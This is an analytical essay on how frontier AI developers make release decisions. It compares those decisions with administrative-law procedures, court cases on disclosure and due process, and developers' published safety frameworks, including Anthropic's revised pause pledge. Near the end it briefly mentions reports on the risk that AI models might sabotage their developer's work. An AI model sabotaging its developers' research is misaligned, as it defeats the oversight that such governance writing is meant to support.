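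These figures do not show that the analysis itself takes so long, because the Council, a White House office, did not subtract periods when work had stopped or try to identify causes of delay. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental review is rarely the main reason a project is late, and that up to 98% of decisions avoid a full statement; the Council puts that share at about 99%. Shorter studies are faster but still take months. Environmental assessments at the Department of Transportation that began and ended between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average.

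The effects of the statements are harder to establish. Their median length peaked at 490 pages in 2016 and fell to 312 in 2019, according to the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank. It also found that agencies which spent longer preparing their documents won more often in court, though this does not show that they made better decisions. Agencies that worked quickly, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face a lawsuit. This is only a correlation, and the Forest Service may attract lawsuits because of what it approves rather than how fast it writes.

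To learn whether a statement changed a decision, a researcher would have to know what the agency would have decided without it. The Council's data don't help, because the Council left out every statement it knew an agency had withdrawn or cancelled. Some of those agencies may have dropped a project because of what the statement showed, although others surely ran out of money or political support. The evidence on how long statements take is therefore much better than the evidence on what good they do, which makes the procedure look worse than it may be.

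A developer that wanted to evade the exercise would list alternatives nobody could support, such as cancelling the model, so that its own plan looked moderate. It could also describe the harm narrowly. The Supreme Court ruled in the 2025 Utah railway case that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, and a developer could argue that its users' actions are separate too.

### A hearing or a panel of experts

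If the committee still has to choose between the two tests, it could hold something like a trial. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stop someone's welfare payments. The recipient must receive notice with reasons, and may bring a lawyer, present evidence in person and confront hostile witnesses. An impartial decision-maker must rely only on the law and the evidence presented at the hearing, and must explain the result. In the invented case, the company's scientists and the outside tester would question each other in front of someone with no stake in the launch. This might reveal that the company's team had stopped after a few attempts, or that the outside tester had given credit for answers that would fail in a laboratory.

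Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to two not to extend this right to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received benefits for several years when a state agency reviewed his answers to a questionnaire, along with reports from his doctor and an independent consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He could have a hearing only after the payments stopped. The majority found this sufficient. It thought an earlier hearing would add less than it did in welfare cases, which often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Disability decisions, it reasoned, mostly depend on medical reports, and doctors explain themselves well in writing.

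A developer probably does not need a trial-type hearing over a release decision, because specialists can compare prompts, transcripts and scoring rules on paper. A hearing would be more useful if someone suspected the developer of hiding results, but it would be slow. People who asked for a disability hearing in the 1970s waited 10 to 11 months for a decision. A developer that preferred delay to an adverse finding could prolong the hearing by handing over documents late or sending a witness who had not run the tests.

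A committee of outside experts would be quicker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults such committees about some new drugs, and the nuclear regulator has one for reactor safety. Members read the application, question the applicant and the agency's staff, and give advice that the agency may reject. In the invented case, three virologists and a statistician could read both sets of transcripts, question both teams and report in about two weeks, which would delay the launch by a few days. They might find that the better tools explain the whole gap between the scores. The company would then have to consider whether real users could get those tools, which is a more useful question than whose test was right.

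The panel could work this fast only if the developer had appointed its members and settled confidentiality terms months earlier. Few people know enough about both virology and AI testing, and some of them already work for developers or testers. A developer could choose sympathetic members, ask them a narrow question or ignore their answer. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 after its outside advisers voted against it. Agencies have good reason to keep the final decision, since advisers are sometimes wrong and aren't responsible for the outcome. But a developer that rejects its panel's advice should at least have to explain why in the memo.

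### When the model changes after the tests

Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse more biology questions six days before launch. Both evaluations are now of a model it will not release. Something like this happened in autumn 2026, when OpenAI replaced a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported a problem with it. A developer that had to repeat every test after every adjustment might never release anything, but if it never had to repeat any, its published results could come from a different model than the one people use.

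Caputo proposes a way to handle the same problem when government agencies use AI to help decide matters such as disability claims. An agency would have to take further steps only after a "material" change to its AI system. He suggests looking at whether the change alters the system's outcomes, the factors behind its outputs, its effects on different groups, or its basic architecture. For outcomes, the agency would set a numerical trigger in advance. After a material change, it would update its file on the system, notify the public, and explain what it expects the change to do. These steps take less work than notice and comment. Caputo borrows the idea from the requirement that an agency's proposal foreshadow its final rule.

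His proposal concerns agencies that use AI, so it needs some adapting for companies that release it. A disability claimant cares about the share of claims the system approves. The comparable figure for a release decision would be how often the model gives usable help on a fixed set of dangerous questions. Effects on different groups would include whether some customers receive a version without the usual filters. New software tools should also count, because a model with access to laboratory software can do more even without retraining.

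The refusal training in the invented case would be material, since the developer did it to change the result that the two tests measured. The developer would have to rerun at least the biology tests. That might take several days, but it could reveal that the new training had failed, or that the model now refuses plainly worded requests but still answers disguised ones. A developer could get around the rule by dividing a large change into small ones and comparing each version only with the one before. Always comparing with the last version that went through the full tests would prevent this. Someone at the company would still have to judge what is material days before a launch, when they would have an incentive to decide that little had changed.

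### Is the extra step worth the delay?

The Court's opinion in Eldridge's case contains a general test for deciding how much procedure is enough. The U.S. Supreme Court told judges to consider three factors. They are the private interest that the government's action will affect; the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's own interest, including the money and work that more procedure would require. The Court wrote no formula, but the factors fit a simple inequality. An additional procedure is worth having if

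(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

Here p₀ is the chance of a wrongful release under the existing procedure, and p₁ is the chance with the additional procedure. H is the expected harm from a wrongful release. C is the burden of the additional procedure, including what users lose while they wait and the risk of holding back a harmless model.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing the model if it relies only on its own test. An expert panel would reduce that to 6%, and a full hearing to 5%. Each day of delay costs $2 million. The panel costs $1 million and delays the launch by five days, so C is $11 million. The hearing costs $5 million and delays it by 90 days, so C is $185 million. An attack with the model's help would do $500 billion of damage. The last number needed is the chance that a wrongful release leads to such an attack.

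| Chance of an attack after a wrongful release | Expected harm (H) | Benefit of the panel (cost $11 million) | Benefit of the hearing (cost $185 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $200 million | $250 million |

If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, neither the panel nor the hearing is worth its cost. At 1 in 1,000, only the panel is. At 1 in 100, both are, but the developer should still choose the panel, because the hearing would prevent only $50 million more in expected harm and cost $174 million more. Whether to have a panel at all depends almost entirely on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

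Even the error rate is difficult to establish. Eldridge's supporters pointed to how often officials reversed decisions on appeal, but the rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on what one counted. The U.S. Supreme Court gave these figures little weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. Social Security had many cases to count, whereas developers make few release decisions and have no appeal process to show which of them were wrong.

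Parts of the Court's reasoning do not apply to frontier models. It held that procedures should be designed for typical cases, not rare exceptions. This makes sense for disability payments, where one error affects one household. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, most of the expected harm comes from the exceptions. The Court was also reassured that a claimant who eventually won would receive all the missing payments. Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that Eldridge had meanwhile lost his home and that his family had to sleep in one bed. A mistaken release may be even harder to undo, particularly if people can download the model.

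The majority gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the officials who designed the procedure, because Congress had put them in charge of the programme, but Congress has not given AI developers any such responsibility for safety.

The largest difference is whose interests are at risk. Eldridge stood to lose his own income, so he had good reason to take part, and he knew things about his health that the agency did not. A wrongful release would harm third parties, who don't know they are the ones at risk, have no access to the test results, and would get no notice of a hearing. The company does take part, but it wants to launch. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, then in the middle row of the table the panel is worth $2 million to it and costs $11 million. A developer that did this calculation honestly but counted only its own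 losses would launch on the 20th without a panel.

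## How does it change matters that developers are private firms?

A developer that releases a model without consulting an expert panel or writing a memo breaks no rule of administrative law, because that law binds government. An agency may act only where a statute gives it power and owes some procedure to the people it governs, while a company may do whatever the law does not forbid and owes the public no hearing or explanation. An insurance company could challenge the repeal of the airbag rule in court, but someone who thinks a new model is dangerous cannot ask a court to review its release as arbitrary.

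Private status also protects the company from procedures that others want to impose. Congress can order an agency to publish its test data, and the agency has no constitutional right to refuse, but a company can raise several rights against the same order.

### An important service is not a government function

The Constitution's guarantees of due process and free speech restrain government. Under the state action doctrine, they apply to private parties only in a few circumstances. A leading recent case is *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York State required cable companies to set aside channels for the public, and New York City picked a private non-profit to run the ones in Manhattan. The non-profit suspended two producers after showing their film, which criticised it. They sued, claiming it had violated their right to free speech.

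In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the producers. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a private body can become a state actor if it performs a traditional and exclusive government function, if government compels it to take a particular action, or if the two act jointly. The Court stressed that "very few" functions, such as running elections, meet the first test, and that running a forum for speech does not. It added that a government licence, contract, monopoly or extensive regulation does not turn a firm into a state actor. The four dissenters thought the city had obtained the channels for public use and could not shed its duties by hiring someone else to run the channels.

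An older case deals more directly with the kind of procedures developers might owe. Metropolitan Edison, a private utility in Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity in 1971, and she argued that it owed her notice and a hearing first. The company was state-licensed, heavily regulated and nearly a monopoly, but the Supreme Court held in 1974 that it was still private, so due process did not apply. Government has never had a monopoly on training or releasing AI models, and for some time households will depend on electricity at least as much as on an AI model, so a developer won't become a state actor merely because its product is important.

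If government officials and a developer jointly decided who could use a model, an excluded customer might have a constitutional claim. It is hard to predict how a court would treat that claim, and a comment in the Yale Journal on Regulation called the state action doctrine as a whole arguably incoherent. But the doctrine only determines what the Constitution itself requires, so legislatures can still pass statutes that require private firms to follow procedures.

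### Do the reasons in the nuclear case carry over?

In Vermont Yankee, the Supreme Court told judges not to impose extra procedures on agencies, and developers might ask for the same restraint. Much of the Court's reasoning depended on the Administrative Procedure Act, in which Congress had already settled how much procedure agencies owe. Congress has set no such minimum for the release of a frontier model. California and New York have passed laws on safety frameworks, but those cover only part of the decision. A court that required more of a developer would therefore not be overriding a choice Congress had made. It would still need a legal ground, such as negligence, because the lack of a statute doesn't itself give a court authority to impose requirements.

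The Atomic Energy Commission also had a public mandate. The president appointed its members, the Senate confirmed them, and Congress could change their powers if it disliked how they used them. A developer's directors answer to shareholders, and the public has no comparable way to replace them if they design a poor procedure.

The argument from expertise applies to developers better than the other arguments do, but developers earn money from a release, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission was not selling electricity from the reactor at Vernon. Even the Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly for that reason. Expertise is a good reason to let developers help design the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone when they have tested enough.

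Rehnquist's worry that judges would fault a procedure in hindsight applies to companies too, and it is a reason to write requirements down beforehand.

Judges could leave an agency's procedure alone because they would still review its reasons and evidence. Nobody routinely reviews a developer's reasons and evidence. A court sees its files only if someone sues and obtains them through discovery, and nothing in administrative law requires it to create them. Some duty to keep a record therefore matters more for a developer than for an agency, which has to produce one anyway.

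### Private bodies that owe a fair hearing

Some private organisations already have to follow procedures much like a government agency's. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private wire connections to two securities firms run by Harold Silver in Dallas. It gave him no notice or hearing and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that the exchange had violated antitrust law. A group of competitors had cut off a rival, and the exchange could not justify this as self-regulation because it had not let him answer the charges.

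Congress later wrote such procedures into securities law. An exchange that disciplines a member must bring specific charges, let the member respond, keep a record and state its reasons. The SEC can review the decision, and most changes to the exchange's rules need SEC approval. Similar duties bind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokers. Courts have mostly declined to treat FINRA as a state actor, so its members rely on the statute for these protections.

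Judges have sometimes imposed procedural duties on private bodies without legislation. California courts require fair procedure from private bodies that control access to a profession. In Potvin v. Metropolitan Life (2000), an insurer had dropped an obstetrician from its list of preferred doctors under a contract that let it do so without cause. The California Supreme Court held that he could be entitled to notice and a chance to respond if the insurer had so much market power that removal would seriously impair an ordinary doctor's practice.

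A security researcher could try a similar argument if a developer banned them from a model their work depended on. The doctrine does little for someone worried about a release, because it protects a known person whom a private body excludes from something valuable, not the many unknown people a release puts at risk. The stock-exchange rules are a better precedent for release decisions because a public agency reviews both the rules and the results. They also show how much legislation it took to make a private body behave somewhat like a public one.

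### Should firms act more like agencies?

Two legal scholars have argued for extending public procedures to companies, for different reasons. In *Regulation as Delegation*, Kenneth Bamberger (2006) examined laws that set a broad goal, such as managing a risk, and let each firm decide how to meet it. He argued that such laws in effect delegate a regulator's decisions to firms. Legislatures do this because firms have better information, but firms' routines and biases can keep managers from noticing a risk, particularly one that doesn't fit how they measure success. He therefore wanted to hold firms accountable for how they use this discretion, with methods adapted from administrative law.

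Rory Van Loo (2021) argued in *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* that legislators and regulators should set procedural rules for how large technology platforms decide disputes, such as whether to remove a seller's account or which of two people to believe about what happened in a rented flat. Federal law already sets such rules for some private decisions. For example, a credit card company that receives a written complaint about a billing error must acknowledge it within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles.

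Bamberger's argument fits release decisions better, at least where a statute requires a developer to manage catastrophic risk but does not specify how. It is less useful where no statute exists, because then no public power has passed to the firm. Van Loo's argument does not depend on delegation, but it mainly helps people with individual disputes. Evelyn Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) criticised the focus on such disputes, arguing that appeals over single posts leave the more important choices about how a platform designs its systems largely untouched. Releasing a model is a system-level choice of this kind.

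A deeper objection is that following public procedures would not give a developer public authority. These procedures make an agency's decisions more legitimate because elected politicians gave the agency its task, and officials or courts can correct it. A developer could publish a draft biology threshold and receive thousands of comments, but the commenters could not vote out its directors or make it respond. The developer would still bear the expense and delay of the procedure, and it might cite the comments as evidence that the public had agreed to the risk.

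This objection is strong against public comment and open hearings, which are worth much less if the decision-maker can ignore them, but weaker against written reasons and records. A memo explaining why the committee trusted one biology test over another can expose a mistake even if no one elected the committee, and a regulator or court can examine it later.

### What company law already demands

Directors have procedural duties, but they owe them to the company and its shareholders. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interest. Unless a challenger rebuts that presumption, a court will not ask whether the decision was wise.

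Directors can lose the presumption by deciding carelessly. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, based mostly on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. Delaware soon let companies excuse directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, but not for bad faith.

Under the 1996 Caremark decision, a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious compliance problems to its attention, and must respond to warnings. Plaintiffs rarely win such cases, but in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after listeria in its products killed three people. According to the complaint, no board committee oversaw food safety, the board set aside no regular time to discuss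 it, and managers received alarming test results that did not reach the directors. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed food-safety regulations, but the court replied that this did not show that the board itself had monitored safety.

A case later that year is even closer to AI evaluations. Clovis Oncology had counted tumour responses that its trial protocol excluded when it reported results for a cancer drug. A Delaware judge declined to dismiss a claim that the directors had ignored signs of this. In 2021 another judge declined to dismiss a claim that Boeing's board had failed to monitor aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

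Tests for catastrophic misuse are probably as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, the ice cream maker. A careful board would make sure it heard about two conflicting biology tests before launch, but it could discuss them in good faith and still release the model. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to extend directors' duty to monitor from breaches of law to ordinary business risk. A statute that makes a developer follow its safety framework therefore strengthens company law, because directors must then monitor compliance with a legal obligation. Even so, the people a model might harm can't sue directors for breaching this duty. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually after the damage has occurred.

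Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations. Delaware requires directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This lets a board delay a model even if doing so reduces profits, but it gives the public little control over that choice. Only shareholders with a sufficient stake, generally 2%, may sue over the balance, and courts defer to an informed and disinterested decision. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general used bargaining power over that one company to obtain a stricter commitment that its directors would disregard shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions.

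### Which disclosures can a state compel?

A law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) explains that whether a court upholds such a law can depend on which of three standards it applies. Strict scrutiny, the usual standard when government dictates what a speaker must say, requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it.

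If the speech is commercial, judges may apply the intermediate Central Hudson test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test comes from Zauderer (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised that losing clients would owe no fee to disclose that those clients might still owe costs. Under this test, a state may compel factual and uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest, unless the burden is undue.

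In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court ruled for pregnancy centres that objected to a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. It held that abortion was a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that many other disclosures are controversial too, or are not commercial speech at all. The results below come from California cases, all but one in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Most are preliminary rulings.

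| Required disclosure | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about mobile phone radiation (2019) | Zauderer | Allowed |
| Social media companies' reports on hate speech, misinformation and similar topics (X Corp. v. Bonta, 2024) | Strict | Blocked |
| Reports on online risks to children (2024) | Strict | Blocked |
| Summary of AI training data (X.AI v. Bonta, district court, March 2026) | Central Hudson | Allowed for now |
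| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys (November 2026) | Intermediate | Allowed for now |
| Emissions from suppliers and customers (November 2026) | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risk (November 2026) | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |

The AI case concerns Assembly Bill 2013, a California law that requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI asked for an order blocking the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) includes extracts in which he reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. But he applied the Central Hudson test rather than the more lenient Zauderer test, and he saw a "distinct possibility"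 that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November.

Those judges mentioned recent disclosure rulings, including the Ninth Circuit's climate decision of nine days earlier, which may matter more for frontier AI than the training-data case. The majority allowed California to demand factual emissions data from a company's own operations. It compared these figures to product warnings for investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The majority objected to the climate-risk reports because companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and say how climate change should affect their plans. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core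 California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject.

Under this reasoning, a state could probably make a developer publish its test scores, the number of attempts it gave the model and the safeguards it switched on, because these are facts about its own product. A required estimate of the model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk reports. California's Senate Bill 53 requires disclosures about risk assessment, so parts of it could be vulnerable. The state could answer that developers are describing their own products under frameworks they wrote, and that buyers want to know whether those products are safe. Both points are reasonable, but no court has ruled on them.

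The boundary could move again. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, one of the three judges in the climate case would have blocked even the factual emissions reports, reasoning that investors' interest in information does not make it commercial speech. A legislature that requires both facts and predictions in one statute also risks losing the factual requirements if a court blocks the predictive ones. The trial judge must now decide whether the emissions law can survive without its requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions. If it can't, companies may no longer have to report their own emissions.

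This complicates the least burdensome procedure for a release decision, the written memo. If a law requires a developer to publish its reasons, the developer must disclose its judgements as well as facts. A law that requires the developer to show the memo only to a regulator may be easier to defend, but the public would see less.

### Approval as a prior restraint

If a regulator can stop a release, the developer has a different First Amendment argument, that the rule is a prior restraint. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. But they have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They rely on a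 1990s case in which judges protected the source code of an encryption program but not the object code that only a machine reads. A developer would reply that the weights exist to produce text for people. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, and they advise lawmakers to plan for a high level of protection.

To ban the publication of AI research, the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. This standard comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A licensing scheme can survive a legal challenge more easily than a ban if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify a refusal. A scheme that applies regardless of what the speech says may not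 need these safeguards.

Tests for biological misuse examine the content of a model's output, so Mark and Scher accept that a court might apply strict scrutiny. They take encouragement from a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without requiring proof of a planned attack. The ruling allows government to act against future harm, which they think helps a rule on biological weapons more than one on loss of control over AI. The comparison is imperfect because the case concerned help for named foreign organisations, whereas a model's users are mostly ordinary customers.

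These safeguards would give the developer procedural rights against an approval agency. The agency would have to decide quickly, give a reason that fits the published standard and defend a refusal in court. An agency that could restart a 30-day clock whenever it wanted more tests would struggle to meet the first requirement. People who might be harmed by a bad release would get no equivalent rights unless the legislature added them.

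### Trade secrets and inspections

Test records can contain trade secrets, which the Constitution may protect as property. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled on Monsanto's objection to the disclosure of its pesticide data. It held that disclosure could be a taking that required compensation if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality, but not if it had submitted the data after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure. Clearly warning companies that their data may be disclosed does not always protect the state, though. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

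xAI raised this argument too. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the company argued that the training-data law compels it to disclose trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. Bernal still refused to block the law, and his order complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. A developer that named a particular testing method and explained how rivals could copy it would have a better case. It would be weaker against a regulator that kept the method confidential.

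The Fourth Amendment limits how inspectors can get such records. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that an Idaho contractor could turn away a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. Inspectors can get a warrant without evidence of a violation if they use a neutral plan to choose which businesses to visit. The Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun sales. In 2015 it refused to add hotels to that group, and held that a hotel must have a chance to contest a demand for its guest register before a neutral decision-maker. AI development has a much shorter history of regulation than hotels, so developers probably have the same right. A statute can give them that chance through a warrant or subpoena process, but a dispute over a subpoena could easily outlast a developer's final weeks of testing before a release.

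## What happens when developers write their own procedures?

A developer that writes its own procedure avoids most of these constitutional disputes, because nobody compels it to publish or hand over anything. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. METR found that nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve described some form of accountability and a way to update the framework.

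### What developers do better than regulators

Developers learn from running the tests. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, called for a full round of evaluations every three months. The company found that this schedule kept its teams running tests when they should have been improving them, and a year later it extended the interval to six months. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too fast for its board to approve each one. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records both decisions. An outside regulator would probably have taken much longer to notice that the three-month rule was making the tests worse.

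Developers can also act on a result within a day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still preparing. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests only a few days old. A regulator could issue a warning just as quickly, but only if it already had the results.

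A company needs no legal grounds to stop its own release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September over faults that its framework's capability thresholds don't cover. A regulator that could act only on thresholds in a statute would have had to allow the release or stretch the statute to cover those faults, and OpenAI could have challenged that interpretation in court.

The same freedom lets a company approve a model that worries its own testers, or change a rule it is about to break. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, did not. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a self-written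 procedure would not have prevented it from doing so.

### Who signs off, and who can object?

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ considerably in their procedures. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
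|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, after advice from a Safety Advisory Group | A governance review, with no person or body named |
| Who can object | Staff, through comments on drafts and anonymous reports of breaches; sometimes the board and a separate trust | The advisory group; the board can reverse a decision | Little specified |
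| What the company records | Risk Reports every three to six months, with a public version | Internal reports on capabilities and safeguards; public findings for major releases | Safety cases; no commitment to publish test results |
| How the document changes | The board approves changes after consulting the trust; public change log | An update policy; last revised in April 2025 | Corporate governance bodies review updates |

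Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, both carries out the policy and approves decisions under it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, normally learn of a Risk Report's approval afterwards. They must approve it themselves if the company's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. This exception is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument.

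OpenAI has a more formal internal critic, the Safety Advisory Group, which receives the test results and recommends what to do. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse it. This gives OpenAI a clearer route for reversing a bad decision than Anthropic's policy describes. In May 2026 OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and some of its internal practices go beyond the law.

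Anthropic offers more than OpenAI to staff who think their company has broken its own rules. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. The company promises to protect them from retaliation. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, so many people could challenge a misleading public version. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblowing policy, but Stelling and colleagues found no promise against retaliation in it.

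None of this guarantees a dated explanation before each launch. Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with every model, although it promises a separate analysis when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it starts using a powerful model internally between two reports, it has to discuss in the next report whether that decision still looks reasonable. This review may be useful, but by then the company knows how the decision turned out and can choose its reasons accordingly.

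Anthropic can also publish a change on the day it takes effect. Even a duty to follow published rules until they change, like the one in Accardi, would therefore delay a determined board only for the time it takes to meet. The company issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the later changes look like improvements, such as giving the trust power to order an outside review. Two of them revised the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic says has been hard to define.

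### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% and published their reasons. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three groups, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

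| | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 51% | 75% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copies the best-scoring practice for each criterion from its competitors. Its governance score is almost four times the median, so most companies could greatly improve their procedures by adopting practices that others already use. It scores only 28% on risk analysis, which suggests that nobody in the industry does this well yet.

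Nine of the twelve developers scored at least 50% for saying how they decide whether to go ahead. Scores for oversight were much lower. Seven developers scored 10% or less on having a function that can challenge management, and seven scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and their conduct can be better or worse. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company could also score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch anything. The scoring involves judgement, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little. In a few places the text and the tables differ by a point or two. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework.

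The benchmark scores firm promises higher than discretion. That is reasonable for a document meant to hold a company to account, but it penalises a company that admits it doesn't yet know which test it will need. The study also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the current one. Under the current version, outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports may publish their criticism freely, apart from confidential information. The policy would therefore probably no longer score zero on interference, but it would probably lose points on its commitment to pause.

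### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced this commitment with a conditional promise in its rewrite of 24 February 2026.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. Both involve a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automated research may plausibly explain. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor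 with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic's reason for changing its pledge to pause is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If others continued with weak protections, they would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible, and changing a promise openly in advance is better than breaking it when it comes due. But a pledge to pause matters most when a competitor is close, since a company with a long lead gives up little by waiting. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had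 broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

The timing makes the rewrite harder to judge from outside. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. The rewritten policy has no separate threshold at that level. Anthropic had already begun writing reports on the danger that its models might sabotage its work, so it had not ignored the risk. Still, an outsider cannot tell whether the company dropped a poor measure or a rule that was about to become burdensome.

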